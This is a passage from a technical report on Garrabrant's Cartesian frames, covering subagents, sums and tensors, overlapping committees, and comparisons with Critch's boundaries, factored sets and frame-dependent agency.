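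Garrabrant compares the example with mixed strategies, in which a player randomises over pure strategies. Alice's third row is a mixture of the other two, and Bob acts like a coin flip that the rest of the environment can't see. Garrabrant informally conjectures that two finite frames are subagents of each other exactly when we can turn one into the other by adding and deleting something like mixed strategies.

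He also found that this fails for infinite frames. In one version of his counterexample, an agent names a positive whole number and one of two prizes, while the environment secretly names a number or declines to. The agent wins the prize if the numbers match, and otherwise gets nothing. Suppose the agent gives up the option "1, first prize" and later gives up "1, second prize". The environment's choice of 1 now never leads to a prize, so it duplicates the choice to decline. If we merge these two choices and renumber the rest, we get the original frame back. The agent who has given up only one option is therefore both a subagent and a superagent of the agent who has given up none. Both steps are commitments, so distinguishing the two kinds of subagent doesn't prevent this.

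### Subagents with nothing to do

The frame ⊤ has one option for the agent and no circumstances, so its matrix has one row and no cells. It is a subagent of every frame, because the covering definition sets a condition for each of the subagent's circumstances and ⊤ has none. Every frame is a subagent of ⊥, whose agent chooses the world outright.

⊤ looks less like a small agent when we consider what it can do. A row without cells lies inside every set of worlds, so ⊤'s agent can "ensure" anything, even an impossibility. A subagent with at least one circumstance can't ensure an impossibility, and the covering definition supplies a morphism from its frame to the superagent's, so the superagent can ensure everything the subagent can. A modeller who finds ⊤ distracting could therefore exclude frames without circumstances and lose very little.

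For any set of worlds S, the agent of the frame 1_S is a powerless observer. The frame has a single option and one circumstance for each world in S, so the environment alone picks the world. In reply to a reader of *Subagents of Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant gave a test for when 1_S is a subagent of a frame C: every world in S must appear in some row of C that lies entirely in S.

The agent who must decide, without looking outside, whether to carry an umbrella has two rows, "always" and "never". Let S be the set of worlds with an umbrella. Only the "always" row lies inside S, and it contains both umbrella worlds, so an observer who can only watch the umbrella being carried is a subagent. Now let S be the set of worlds with an umbrella or rain. The agent can also ensure this S by always carrying the umbrella, but the "always" row leaves out the world with rain and no umbrella, so the observer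 of this larger S is not a subagent.

If S contains all four worlds, neither row has to be removed, and the observer is a subagent again. This case is multiplicative, and it holds for any frame in which every world is possible. The modeller moves all of the agent's choices into the environment, leaving an agent with one option. In this sense, the secretary who attends every meeting but has no influence on decisions is a subagent of both committees.

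As a result, even separate agents have a subagent in common. Ann and Cy share the powerless observer of all eight worlds, but they share no subagent with a real choice. In any given circumstance, the worlds a shared subagent can choose between differ at most in Ann's switch, because it is a subagent of Ann, and at most in Cy's, because it is also a subagent of Cy. So those worlds can't differ at all, and the subagent has no influence. Without the requirement that the shared subagent make a choice that matters, every pair of agents in the switches example would overlap.

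### The stricter notion of a subobject

A category theorist who commented on *Subagents of Cartesian Frames* pointed out that Garrabrant's definition of a subagent is looser than category theory's standard notion of one object inside another, the *subobject*. A subobject of D is an object with a monomorphism into D, which is roughly a morphism that loses no information about its source. Two such objects count as the same subobject if each maps into D through the other. The commenter calculated that a monomorphism between Cartesian frames C and D is a morphism (g, h) from C to D in which g sends different options to different options and h reaches every circumstance of C.

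The subobject's agent has some of D's options and may be unable to tell some of D's circumstances apart. Every subobject is also a subagent, since its one morphism covers all of C's circumstances, but many subagents are not subobjects. The commenter's most obvious example was ⊤, which usually has no morphism into the frames it is supposed to be a subagent of.

The stricter notion avoids making Alice and the team each a part of the other, because two finite frames can be subobjects of each other only if they are the same apart from names. Alice has three options and the team has two, so any map from her options to the team's must send at least two of hers to the same one. But subobjects are sensitive to duplicates. A driver whose table lists the left and right lanes of the highway separately is not a subobject of the same driver with the lanes merged, although Garrabrant treats the two frames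 as interchangeable.

More importantly, subobjects leave out team members. Bo is not a subobject of P, because a single map h would have to send P's two circumstances onto his four. The football player is not a subobject of the team either, since the player has about 2.1 million circumstances and the team has 2,048. A subobject of D is always an additive subagent, because once we merge duplicates it is D with some options deleted. The standard notion therefore captures only commitments. The commenter suspected that Garrabrant might have avoided it deliberately, and suggested that monomorphisms could still be useful for breaking other morphisms into simpler ones. But we need the looser relation to describe how a committee contains its members.

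## Combining agents, and a test on overlapping committees

The subagent relation compares two existing frames. Garrabrant's theory also has operations that build a new frame from two old ones, and he intends one of them, the *tensor*, to give the team that two agents would form. If the tensor worked for every pair of agents, we could use it to calculate the team that P and Q form. It works for Ann and Bo but fails for P and Q, for almost the same reason that a normal-form game does.

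### Acting as one agent or the other

A simpler operation, the *sum*, combines two agents into one that can act as either. In *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames* (2020), Garrabrant describes Rebecca, who may see herself as a chess player choosing an opening, or as someone who could put her plate down on the chessboard and have lunch. The sum of these two agents is a Rebecca who can decide between chess and lunch.

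Let C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆) be frames over the same worlds. Their sum is

C ⊕ D = (A ⊔ B, E × F, ⋄),

where A ⊔ B contains all of C's options and all of D's, kept distinct. A circumstance is a pair (e, f). If the agent picks an option a from A, the world is a · e, and if it picks an option b from B, the world is b ⋆ f. The environment therefore needs two replies ready, one for chess and one for lunch.

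This can produce circumstances that nobody wanted. Garrabrant (2020), in *Sub-Sums and Sub-Tensors*, uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two people each cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The worlds here are Alice's utilities:

| Alice's frame | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
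| **Cooperate** | 2 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 3 | 1 |

An Alice who has committed to cooperating has only the top row, and an Alice who has committed to defecting has only the bottom row. The real Alice can do either, so we might expect the sum of the two committed Alices to be the frame above. In fact it has four columns:

| The sum | Bob cooperates | Bob defects | Bob copies Alice | Bob does the opposite |
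|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Bob can't see Alice's move, so he can't copy or oppose it, and Garrabrant calls the last two columns, where he does, "spurious". These columns affect which move is better for Alice. In her own frame, defecting gives her one more than cooperating in every column. But if Bob copies her, she gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting.

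Alice can ensure the same things in both tables, because this depends only on which worlds appear in each row. A modeller who compared the frames only by what she can ensure would miss the change.

### Acting as a team

The tensor gives an agent that chooses for both of the original agents at once. Its definition is

C ⊗ D = (A × B, M, ⋄),

where M contains every morphism from C to D*, the dual of D. An option for the team is a pair (a, b), as we would expect, but it is less obvious why a circumstance for the team should be a morphism.

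Suppose C is Alice's frame and D is Bob's. From Alice's point of view, Bob is part of the environment. A circumstance for the team must therefore tell us, for each option b that Bob might pick, which circumstance Alice would face. This is a function h from B to E. From Bob's point of view, it must also tell us which circumstance he would face for each of Alice's options, which is a function g from A to F. Both points of view have to lead to the same world:

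a · h(b) = b ⋆ g(a) for every a in A and b in B.

This is the condition for (g, h) to be a morphism from C to D*. When the team chooses the option (a, b) in the circumstance (g, h), the result is the world on which the two sides agree.

One agent can be both an either-or combination and a team. In his *Alignment Newsletter*, Rohin Shah considers Alice, who decides whether to cook or eat out and then picks a recipe or a restaurant. We can see her as a choice between a recipe-picker and a restaurant-picker. We can also see her as a team, in which one member decides whether to cook and the other picks both a recipe and a restaurant in advance. With two recipes and two restaurants, the first description gives 2 + 2 = 4 options. The second gives 2 × 4 = 8, but half of these are duplicates, since the restaurant doesn't matter when Alice cooks and the recipe doesn't matter when she eats out.

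Tensors can have unwanted columns too. Garrabrant's example is a version of the unilateralist's curse, a situation in which any one member of a group can bring about something that affects everyone. Alice and Bob each have a button that destroys the earth. World 0 is the one in which the earth is destroyed, and world 1 is the one in which it survives. Both people have this frame:

| Alice's frame, and Bob's | The other presses | The other doesn't press |
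|---|---|---|
| **Press** | 0 | 0 |
| **Don't press** | 0 | 1 |

Together they settle the matter completely, so their team should have four options and a single circumstance. The tensor has two circumstances:

| The tensor | Nobody else interferes | The earth is destroyed anyway |
|---|---|---|
| **Both press** | 0 | 0 |
| **Only Alice presses** | 0 | 0 |
| **Only Bob presses** | 0 | 0 |
| **Neither presses** | 1 | 0 |

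We can see where the second column comes from by finding all the morphisms. If Alice presses, the earth is destroyed, so g must send her pressing to a circumstance in which it is destroyed even if Bob doesn't press. The only one is "the other presses". By the same reasoning, h must send Bob's pressing to "the other presses". The functions g and h can both send not pressing to "the other doesn't press", which gives the first column, or both send it to "the other presses", which gives the second. If g and h differed here, they would give different worlds for the case in which neither presses.

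### Deleting unwanted columns

Garrabrant fixes this by letting the modeller delete columns from the sum, as long as both original agents are preserved. A *sub-sum* of C and D is their sum with zero or more columns deleted, provided that C's rows alone still form a frame biextensionally equivalent to C, and D's rows alone still form one equivalent to D.

In the prisoner's dilemma there are four columns, so there are 16 ways to choose which to keep. The top row must still contain both 2 and 0, and the bottom row both 3 and 1. Keeping all four columns works, as does deleting any one of them. Only two of the six ways to keep two columns work, and keeping just one never does. That makes 1 + 4 + 2 = 7 sub-sums. One of them is the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Another keeps only the last two columns, which describes a Bob who always reacts to Alice's move, either by copying it or by doing the opposite.

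A *sub-tensor* is a tensor with some columns deleted (or none), subject to a similar condition. Moving Bob's options into the environment must give a frame equivalent to Alice's, and moving Alice's options into the environment must give one equivalent to Bob's. In the doomsday button example, the tensor has two columns, so there are four possible selections. Two of them meet the condition, keeping both columns and keeping only the first. The other two fail because the earth never survives in them, whereas Alice's frame includes a world in which it does.

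Both of the original agents are always subagents of the result. They are additive subagents of a sub-sum and multiplicative subagents of a sub-tensor.

However, the repair gives a set of frames, so the modeller still has to pick one. Garrabrant accepts this, because the extra columns are wrong only under our interpretation of the examples. If a third person also had a button, the tensor with two columns would be the right frame for Alice and Bob. If Bob could see Alice's move, the sum with four columns would be right. The members' frames therefore don't determine the team's frame.

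Shah explains the gap with a possible third person, Charlie. Alice's and Bob's frames each allow for someone else who presses the button. We know that Alice and Bob are each other's "someone else", but the two matrices don't rule out Charlie.

Shah also points out that the problem goes away if the worlds record who pressed, which gives four worlds: nobody, Alice alone, Bob alone and both. The functions g and h then have to agree about each person's button, so g must pass Alice's actual choice to Bob and h must pass Bob's actual choice to Alice. This leaves only one morphism. If we then coarsen the worlds to record only whether the earth survives, we get the team's correct frame. The unwanted column returns if we coarsen before combining. When a modeller needs a coarse picture of a team, it is therefore safer to combine the members in detailed worlds and coarsen the worlds at the end.

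### Combining Ann with Bo, and P with Q

The worlds in the switches example record every switch, so the tensor should work best there. The calculations in the rest of this section are original to this report, although the first has the same form as one Garrabrant gives for three voters.

To combine Ann and Bo, we need the morphisms from Ann's frame to the dual of Bo's. Each morphism is a pair of functions, g and h. The function g takes Ann's setting a to a circumstance for Bo, which consists of a setting for Ann and a setting for Cy. The function h takes Bo's setting b to a circumstance for Ann, which consists of a setting for Bo and a setting for Cy. There are 4 × 4 = 16 possible functions of each kind, so there are 256 possible pairs.

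Very few of these pairs satisfy the condition. The world has Ann at a when we calculate it from her side, so g(a) must put her at a as well. Likewise, h(b) must put Bo at b. Finally, g(a) and h(b) must put Cy at the same setting for every a and every b, which is possible only if Cy's setting never changes. This leaves two morphisms, one with Cy at 0 and one with Cy at 1. The tensor has four options and two circumstances, and its worlds are (a, b, c). This is exactly P's frame:

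Ann ⊗ Bo = P.

In the same way, Bo ⊗ Cy is Q, and P ⊗ Cy is the frame for all three people together. None of these has any unwanted columns.

The circumstances of P ⊗ Q are the morphisms from P's frame to the dual of Q's. In such a morphism, g takes each of P's options to a setting for Ann, who is Q's environment, and h takes each of Q's options to a setting for Cy, who is P's environment. Suppose that P picks (0, 0) and Q picks (1, 0). Then Bo is at 0 in the world given by P's option and h, but at 1 in the world given by Q's option and g. A morphism requires these worlds to be equal, which no choice of g and h can achieve, so there are no morphisms and P ⊗ Q has no circumstances.

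The matrix for P ⊗ Q has a row for each of the 16 strategy combinations from the game between P and Q, but it has no columns. With no columns, the rows are all identical, so the matrix collapses to ⊤, the frame with one option and no circumstances. In the game, half of the combinations still led to a world. The tensor loses those too, because a column must give a world in every row, so a single contradictory row rules out every column.

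Sub-tensors don't help, because they only delete columns and the tensor has none. More generally, Garrabrant notes that if C and D each have at least one possible world and there is no morphism from C to D*, then C and D have no sub-tensor.

The same failure occurs whenever one agent can ensure something that the other can prevent. Suppose that C's agent can ensure a set of worlds S by choosing a, and D's agent can prevent S by choosing b. For any morphism (g, h) from C to D*, the worlds a · h(b) and b ⋆ g(a) must be equal, but the first would be in S and the second outside it. So there is no such morphism. P and Q can't be combined because P can ensure that Bo's switch is at 1 and Q can prevent it. For the same reason, Bo can't be combined with P or with a second copy of himself.

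Garrabrant regards the tensor as an operation for disjoint agents. Like a normal-form game, it assumes that the agents can choose independently. But a game requires this of all its players from the start, whereas a modeller can have frames for both P and Q and face a problem only when trying to combine them.

Two agents can have a non-empty tensor and still be unable to form a team. If we add a ninth world to the example, in which a meteor hits before anyone can touch a switch, and give P's and Q's frames an extra column for it, then P ⊗ Q has one circumstance. P and Q don't contradict each other there, because the meteor hits whatever they choose. But there is still no sub-tensor, because we can't recover either committee's frame from a single column in which every entry is the meteor world. The existence of a sub-tensor is therefore a better test of whether two agents can form a team than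 a non-empty tensor is.

The sum, by contrast, works for P and Q. P ⊕ Q has 4 + 4 = 8 options and 2 × 2 = 4 circumstances, and it describes someone who can take the place of either committee but not both. The 16 combinations of options also make sense in a related operation called the *product*, where the agent picks an option for each committee and the environment decides which committee the agent will be. In both operations only one committee ever acts, so nobody has to reconcile two settings of Bo's switch.

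### Finding the shared part

Frames can still express the overlap of P and Q, because Bo is a subagent of both. (Both committees are also subagents of the three people together, but that tells us little, since every frame over these worlds is.)

This suggests a criterion. Two frames C and D overlap nontrivially if

1. some frame Z is a multiplicative subagent of both, and Z has two options that lead to different worlds in at least one circumstance; and
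2. neither C nor D is a subagent of the other.

The "multiplicative" condition excludes cases like the driver's two alternative promises, and the requirement of two options that lead to different worlds excludes powerless observers.

P and Q meet the criterion. Bo is a multiplicative subagent of both, his choice matters, and there is no morphism between the committees' frames in either direction.

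Ann and Cy don't meet it. In any given circumstance, a subagent of Ann can affect only Ann's switch and a subagent of Cy can affect only Cy's, so a subagent of both can't affect either switch.

Bo is the largest subagent that P and Q share. That is, if Z is a subagent of both P and Q, then Z is a subagent of Bo.

The proof extends the argument about Ann and Cy. Z is a subagent of P, so it can't affect Cy's switch, and it is a subagent of Q, so it can't affect Ann's. In any circumstance e, the option z therefore leads to a world of the form (a, β(z), c), where a and c are fixed and β(z) is the resulting setting of Bo's switch. The covering definition gives a morphism from Z to P that reaches e. This morphism also sends P's other circumstance, in which Cy's switch is the other way, to a circumstance of Z that differs from e only in Cy's switch and has the same β. In the same way, the morphism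 from Z to Q gives a circumstance that differs from e only in Ann's switch, and applying the first step to that circumstance gives one that differs in both. Z therefore has a circumstance for each of the four combinations of Ann's and Cy's settings, all with the same β. Sending z to β(z), and each of Bo's circumstances to the matching one of Z's, gives a morphism from Z to Bo's frame that reaches e. This works for every e, as the covering definition requires.

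The same argument works for any number of people with one switch each. The largest common subagent of two groups is the group of people who belong to both. If nobody belongs to both, it is a powerless observer. In these models, the criterion matches the working definition of nontrivial overlap. It also doesn't require labels on the options, so we can recover Bo from the matrices for P and Q alone.

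Garrabrant and colleagues leave open what structure the subagents of a frame, or of a set of frames, have in general. Two groups of switch-holders always have a largest common subagent, but the proof relies on people being able to set the switches in any combination, and it's not clear how much of the result would hold without that condition.

### When different people have the same frame

The criterion works less well when worlds are coarse. In the doomsday button example, Alice and Bob have identical frames if the worlds record only whether the earth survives. Every frame is a subagent of itself, so Alice's frame is a common subagent of Alice's and Bob's, and its two options lead to different worlds when the other person doesn't press. Alice and Bob are also subagents of each other, so by this criterion they are nested in each other and overlap completely, even though they are two people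 with two buttons.

If the worlds record who pressed, the overlap disappears. Alice's and Bob's buttons are then like Ann's and Cy's switches, so Alice and Bob share no subagent with a choice that matters.

The same thing can happen to two committees that are easy to tell apart, so it isn't limited to extreme cases like that of Alice and Bob, where the worlds leave out everything that distinguishes them. Suppose Ann and Cy keep their switches, but we replace Bo's switch with a button that rings an alarm. A fourth person, Di, has another button for the same alarm. The worlds record Ann's switch, whether the alarm rings, and Cy's switch. P is still Ann and Bo, Q is still Bo and Cy, and a third committee, R, is Di and Cy.

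Q and R have the same frame. In the table, "the other button" means Di's button for Q and Bo's button for R.

| Q's frame, and R's | Ann 0, other button not pressed | Ann 0, other button pressed | Ann 1, other button not pressed | Ann 1, other button pressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cy 0, don't press** | 0, quiet, 0 | 0, rings, 0 | 1, quiet, 0 | 1, rings, 0 |
| **Cy 0, press** | 0, rings, 0 | 0, rings, 0 | 1, rings, 0 | 1, rings, 0 |
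| **Cy 1, don't press** | 0, quiet, 1 | 0, rings, 1 | 1, quiet, 1 | 1, rings, 1 |
| **Cy 1, press** | 0, rings, 1 | 0, rings, 1 | 1, rings, 1 | 1, rings, 1 |

P and Q share Bo, while P and R have no members in common. Both pairs still overlap nontrivially under the criterion, because "someone with a button for the alarm" is a multiplicative subagent of all three committees.

A stricter criterion would require the shared subagent to control some set of worlds. Neither Bo nor Di controls anything here, since each can make the alarm ring but can't keep it quiet if the other presses. The stricter criterion therefore correctly rules out an overlap between P and R. But it also rules out one between P and Q, even though they share Bo and his choice sometimes matters.

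No criterion that uses only the two frames can do better. Q and R have identical frames, so any such criterion must give the same answer for P and Q as for P and R, and one of those answers will be wrong. The stricter criterion does at least avoid reporting an overlap between separate agents. If two agents have a common subagent that controls S and has at least one circumstance, then both agents also control S, and two players who choose independently can never both control S.

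Two committees can also share a member without meeting the criterion, for example when the professor casts two unrelated votes and each committee's frame includes only the vote that concerns it.

Overlap between frames is therefore overlap in power over outcomes, at whatever level of detail the worlds have. It often coincides with sharing a member, and always does when each person has a separate switch and the worlds record all the settings. But a frame does not record who exercises the power, so to tell whether two committees share a member, a modeller must either put that information into the worlds or identify agents by their physical parts.

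## Frames, physical boundaries and factored spaces

If we identify agents by their physical parts, two committees share a member when the same person sits on both, regardless of their Cartesian frames. In *Boundaries vs Frames* (2022), Garrabrant compares this approach with his own and explains why he usually prefers his.

Suppose the world consists of objects, such as atoms, and each object can be in various states. A *boundary* divides the objects into those inside an agent and those outside it. A *frame*, as Garrabrant uses the word here, divides up the possible states of the world instead. If S is the set of all those states, a frame expresses S as a product

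S = A × E,

where A contains the possible states of the agent and E contains those of the environment. Any state in A can occur with any state in E, and each pair gives a different state of the world. (Cartesian frames are less strict, because different pairs can lead to the same world.)

### Two robots and one program

Suppose the two robots that run the same program each turn left (0) or right (1). If we treat each robot as a cell with two states, the world has four states (00, 01, 10 and 11, with robot one first). A boundary with robot one inside and robot two outside gives a frame in which A contains robot one's two moves and E contains robot two's. This works for any boundary and any number of cells, because every state of the inside cells combines with every state of the outside cells to give exactly one state of the whole.

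The reverse does not hold. Suppose robot one always follows the program, and robot two follows it unless a glitch makes it do the opposite.

| | No glitch | Glitch |
|---|---|---|
| **Program: left** | 00 | 01 |
| **Program: right** | 11 | 10 |

Each state appears exactly once, so this is also a frame, with the program as the agent. But no boundary produces it. Changing the inside of a boundary leaves the cells outside unchanged, but changing the program's choice turns both robots, so the boundary would have to contain both. That doesn't work either, because the pair could be in any of four states and the program has only two options.

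Most frames do not come from physical boundaries. Three cells have eight joint states, which can be expressed as a product of a two-way division and a four-way division in 840 ways. Only three of these come from boundaries, one for each choice of the cell separated from the other two.

### What has no atoms of its own

Garrabrant's case for frames rests on things that we can't identify by saying which atoms they are made of. We can do this for Canada and the United States, apart from some doubtful atoms at the border, but a gene has copies in many bodies, a meme (an idea that spreads from person to person) has copies in many heads, and an algorithm can run on several machines at once. He expects such "informational organisms" to become more powerful relative to physical ones. He also points out that a list of basic objects is itself a way of dividing up the possible states, and could be wrong.

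Decision theory gives another reason. To choose, an agent has to think of the world as depending on its action, and a frame specifies that dependence. For example, under *functional decision theory* an agent chooses as if it were deciding for everything that runs the same computation, which fits the program's frame better than robot one's. But someone still has to decide when two computations count as the same. The AI researcher Andrew Critch objects that the theory only moves the problem of drawing boundaries from physical space to a space of algorithms.

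### Critch's boundaries

Critch calls boundaries a missing concept in game theory. His examples include cell membranes, fences, firewalls and national borders. Standard bargaining theories need a *disagreement point*, which is what each side gets if the talks fail. If one side can respond to failed talks by attacking the other, the value of walking away depends on what happened in the talks, and there is no fixed disagreement point. A home that others are not allowed to invade gives its owner something stable to fall back on. Critch therefore hopes boundaries can help determine where bargaining starts.

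*«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022) defines a living system as a part of the world whose boundary approximately separates its interior, or *viscera*, from everything else. The boundary has active features, through which the interior affects the outside, and passive features, through which the outside affects the interior. The boundary and the interior must also make decisions that keep this arrangement going.

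The separation is a kind of *Markov blanket*, a set of variables that screens off an inside from an outside. Once we know the state of the blanket, the inside tells us nothing more about the outside, and vice versa. Critch calls his version "directed" because it distinguishes influence going out from influence coming in, and he measures how much leaks past it each way. Let V be the interior, Out and In the active and passive parts of the boundary, and E the environment, with a prime for the next moment. At each step,

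infiltration = I(V′, Out′ ; E | V, Out, In)

exfiltration = I(In′, E′ ; V | Out, In, E),

where I(X ; Y | Z) is the amount of information that X and Y carry about each other once we know Z. An average or a maximum over time then gives an overall score. For a clerk in a sealed room who deals with the world only through an in-tray and an out-tray, both scores are zero. If the clerk can hear the street through the wall, there is infiltration, and if the street can hear the clerk, there is exfiltration.

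Both scores depend on how probable the histories are. A paper wall scores as well as a brick one if nobody ever makes a noise, so a low score doesn't show that the wall would keep noise out. Moving things are also a problem if each variable describes a fixed region of space, because a cat's skin moves from one region to another. Critch's features don't have to correspond to regions of space, which avoids the problem but makes his boundaries similar to frames. He says his formalism is much like a Cartesian frame extended over time, with the agent split into boundary and viscera.

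This is partly why he objected to Garrabrant's terminology. He wanted to use "boundary" for social boundaries too, which can be hard to describe as physical objects. He proposed "part" and "partition" for dividing objects, and "factor" and "factorization" for dividing states. Garrabrant agreed and said he would mostly use "boundary" for both, though he didn't plan to rename Cartesian frames.

A commenter on *Boundaries vs Frames* suggested that Garrabrant and Critch were answering different questions. Garrabrant wants a language general enough to describe any situation, while Critch wants a condition that a system must meet before we say that it contains an agent. For example, Garrabrant's language should be able to describe a gas in thermal equilibrium, but a good test for agents should find none there. This seems right, and it means that the generality of frames is no argument against Critch's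 definition. A frame can express that a committee has a certain choice, but we would need something like Critch's test to decide whether the committee is worth treating as an agent.

### When the inside and the outside share a border

So far every object has been either inside or outside. Real borders have some width, and Garrabrant prefers to count a *thick boundary* as part of both the agent and the environment. Suppose there are three cells in a row, with the middle one as the border. The inside is then the left and middle cells, and the outside is the middle and right cells. Each has four states, but they have to agree about the middle cell, so only eight of the 16 pairs are possible. S is no longer A × E. Instead,

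S = Σ (A|f) × (E|f), summed over every border state f,

where A|f contains the inside states in which the border is in state f, and E|f contains the matching outside states. With the middle cell at 0 there are 2 × 2 = 4 possibilities, and with it at 1 there are four more. Once we fix the border, the two sides can vary independently.

The arithmetic is the same as for committees P and Q, with Bo's switch as the middle cell. But an agent shares a thick boundary with its own environment, whereas Bo belongs to two agents and is in neither one's environment. A membrane can also lie between a cell and its surroundings without agents on both sides choosing its state, while P and Q were each supposed to be able to set Bo's switch. The sum fixes Bo's setting and lets only Ann and Cy vary, so it leaves out the choice that made the overlap nontrivial.

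### Finite factored sets

In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021), Garrabrant generalises S = A × E to any number of factors. A factor is a question about the state of the world, such as "Where is Ann's switch?", with at least two possible answers. A set of factors is a *factorization* of S if every way of answering all the questions fits exactly one state. The numbers of answers must multiply to the size of S, so a set of seven states has only the trivial factorization, whose one question is "Which state is it?" A set of eight states has 1,681 factorizations, including the one given by the three switches.

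The *history* of a question is the smallest set of factors whose answers settle it. Two questions are *orthogonal* if their histories have no factor in common, and otherwise they are *entangled*. The history of "What does P do?" consists of Ann's and Bo's switches, and the history of "What does Q do?" consists of Bo's and Cy's. The two questions are entangled because both histories contain the switch of Bo, the one member P and Q share. Two Cartesian frames can't always reveal a shared member, but the histories do here because the modeller has already provided one factor per person.

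Orthogonality can also depend on what we already know. Given Bo's setting, the rest of P's choice depends only on Ann and the rest of Q's depends only on Cy, so P and Q are orthogonal given Bo's switch. The two sides of a thick boundary are related in the same way. Knowledge can also create entanglement. If we learn that Ann's and Bo's switches match, we can infer Bo's setting from Ann's, and the history of each has to include both factors.

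In his AXRP interview, Garrabrant translates subagents into this setting. C is a subagent of D if C is orthogonal to the world given D, as when a team member's internal discussions affect the outside world only through the team's official decisions. This definition is rather permissive. If the worlds leave out Cy's switch, Cy's setting is orthogonal to the world given P's choice, so Cy counts as a subagent of a committee that Cy isn't on. The condition also stays the same if C and the world are swapped, and Garrabrant acknowledges that the translation may have lost something.

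### Two factorizations with no common refinement

Garrabrant writes that finite factored sets were largely about finding "the one true underlying factorization". By 2022 he doubted that there is one, because we may want to reason with several frames that no single factorization refines. A factorization refines another if we can group its factors to get the other's. For example, the factorization into three switches refines the one into P's choice and Cy's, because grouping Ann's switch with Bo's gives P's choice.

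The robots give the smallest case of a failure. Besides the trivial factorization, their four states have three:

| Factors | First factor divides the states into | Second factor divides them into |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot one, robot two** | {00, 01} and {10, 11} | {00, 10} and {01, 11} |
| **Robot one, match** | {00, 01} and {10, 11} | {00, 11} and {01, 10} |
| **Robot two, match** | {00, 10} and {01, 11} | {00, 11} and {01, 10} |

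The top row is the physical division into two robots. The middle row is the division into program and glitch, since robot one always follows the program and the robots match unless there is a glitch. These two factorizations have no common refinement. A common refinement would need at least two factors, and it can't have more than two because each factor has at least two answers and the numbers of answers must multiply to four. But a factorization with two factors refines only itself and the trivial one, so it can't refine both the top and middle rows, which are different.

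This less tidy example supports the case against listing only the smallest choosers. The modeller could try to list robot one, robot two and the glitch as three players with two strategies each, but any two of their choices settle the third, so four of the eight combinations are contradictory. If the modeller lists only the two robots, the glitch is neither a player nor a coalition. Neither robot can bring about a mismatch alone. Together they can, but they can also choose which of them turns left. Adding detail to the worlds might produce a finer factorization, but it can't give all three full control of their own questions, because their choices could still contradict one another.

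Even "robot one" can refer to two different Cartesian frames, depending on what stays fixed when it switches from left to right. The world goes from 00 to 10 if robot two's move stays fixed, and from 00 to 11 if the absence of a glitch stays fixed. There is no morphism between the two frames in either direction. They also share no subagent with a real choice, because no column of one has more than one world in common with a column of the other. By the criterion used to recover Bo from P and Q, robot one and the program it runs therefore don't overlap.

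Data can favour one factorization over another. Suppose that the program turns right 70% of the time and that glitches occur 1% of the time, independently of the program. The robots' moves then agree 99% of the time, so they are far from independent of each other, while program and glitch are independent. In the interview, Garrabrant makes a similar point about a number that is 0 or 1 and either blue or green. Someone could describe it by its value and by whether it is "grue", meaning a green 0 or a blue 1. If value and colour are independent, value and grueness usually aren't, which is a reason to treat colour as more basic. However, we can't learn everything an agent could do from past frequencies. A mechanic could turn robot two by hand and leave robot one alone, even if this has never happened.

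Garrabrant's other doubt is that factored sets cannot express the direction of entanglement. Orthogonality is symmetric, so if P is entangled with Q, then Q is entangled with P. The theory says that one question comes *before* another if its history is contained in the other's, but P and Q each have a factor that the other lacks, so neither comes first. Critch's scores, by contrast, distinguish a room that lets sound in from one that lets it out.

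### Factored space models

*Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) recasts the theory as an alternative to causal graphs, which draw arrows from causes to effects. Causal graphs have trouble when one variable is a function of others. Suppose a later quantity depends on the average of several measurements, plus some noise. The measurements add no information about the later quantity once we know the average, and the average adds none once we know the measurements. The rules for reading independence off a graph then imply that the later quantity is independent of both, which is false. A committee's choice is likewise a function of its members' choices, so a modeller who puts both in one causal graph can expect the same trouble.

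A factored space model consists of a factored set of possibly hidden states and a function that gives what we observe in each. Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues call two variables *structurally independent* when their histories share no factor, and extend this to independence given a third variable. Their main theorem is that structural independence holds exactly when the variables are statistically independent under every probability distribution that makes the factors independent. Requiring every such distribution excludes variables that are independent only because the probabilities happen to take particular values. For example, if the robots' program turned right exactly half the time, robot two's move would be statistically independent of the glitch, but at 51% it would not be. The move and the glitch are structurally dependent in both cases.

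Hidden factors help with the alarm example, where Bo's and Di's buttons were indistinguishable in Cartesian frames. A factored space model can have four hidden factors, one for each person's switch or button, even if we observe only Ann's switch, the alarm and Cy's switch. The histories of P's and Q's choices both include Bo's button, while those of P's and R's choices have no factor in common, because R consists of Di and Cy. But the modeller has to supply the hidden factors. A model with a single factor also fits the same observations, and in that model any two variables that can vary are entangled. The 2024 definitions of independence and order are essentially those of 2021, so the doubt about direction remains.

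### Whether there is an agent at all

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, use "frame" in another sense. They argue that whether a system is an agent depends on a *reference frame*, which combines four commitments:

- a boundary between the system and its surroundings;
- a reference object, such as a set of causal variables, for judging whether the system is the source of its own actions;
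- a principle for telling meaningful goals from empty ones;
- a standard for which changes in behaviour count as adapting.

A thermostat stuck at 20 degrees illustrates the problem with goals. We could say its goal is to set the temperature to 20 degrees, just as we could say a rock's goal is to roll downhill. We need a further principle to dismiss these goals as empty, and Abel and colleagues consider the choice of principle arbitrary. They make similar arguments about the other three commitments.

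The definition of a Cartesian frame already includes an agent that chooses. A reference frame supplies the standards for deciding whether something is an agent at all, and the boundary between agent and environment is only one part of it. Cartesian frames also have morphisms that relate one frame to another, while Abel and colleagues leave the mathematical definition of a reference frame to later work. Their argument establishes that we need some standard, but "arbitrary" is too strong if some standards are better than others. They themselves suggest choosing reference frames by how well the frames help us predict or explain what a system does.

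More recent papers have taken both approaches. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) looks for a condition in the system itself. It distinguishes three ordered classes of information processing and reserves genuine agency for systems capable of the highest class. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) lets the observer choose the boundary when designing an experiment, then studies the influence between agent and environment separately in each direction.

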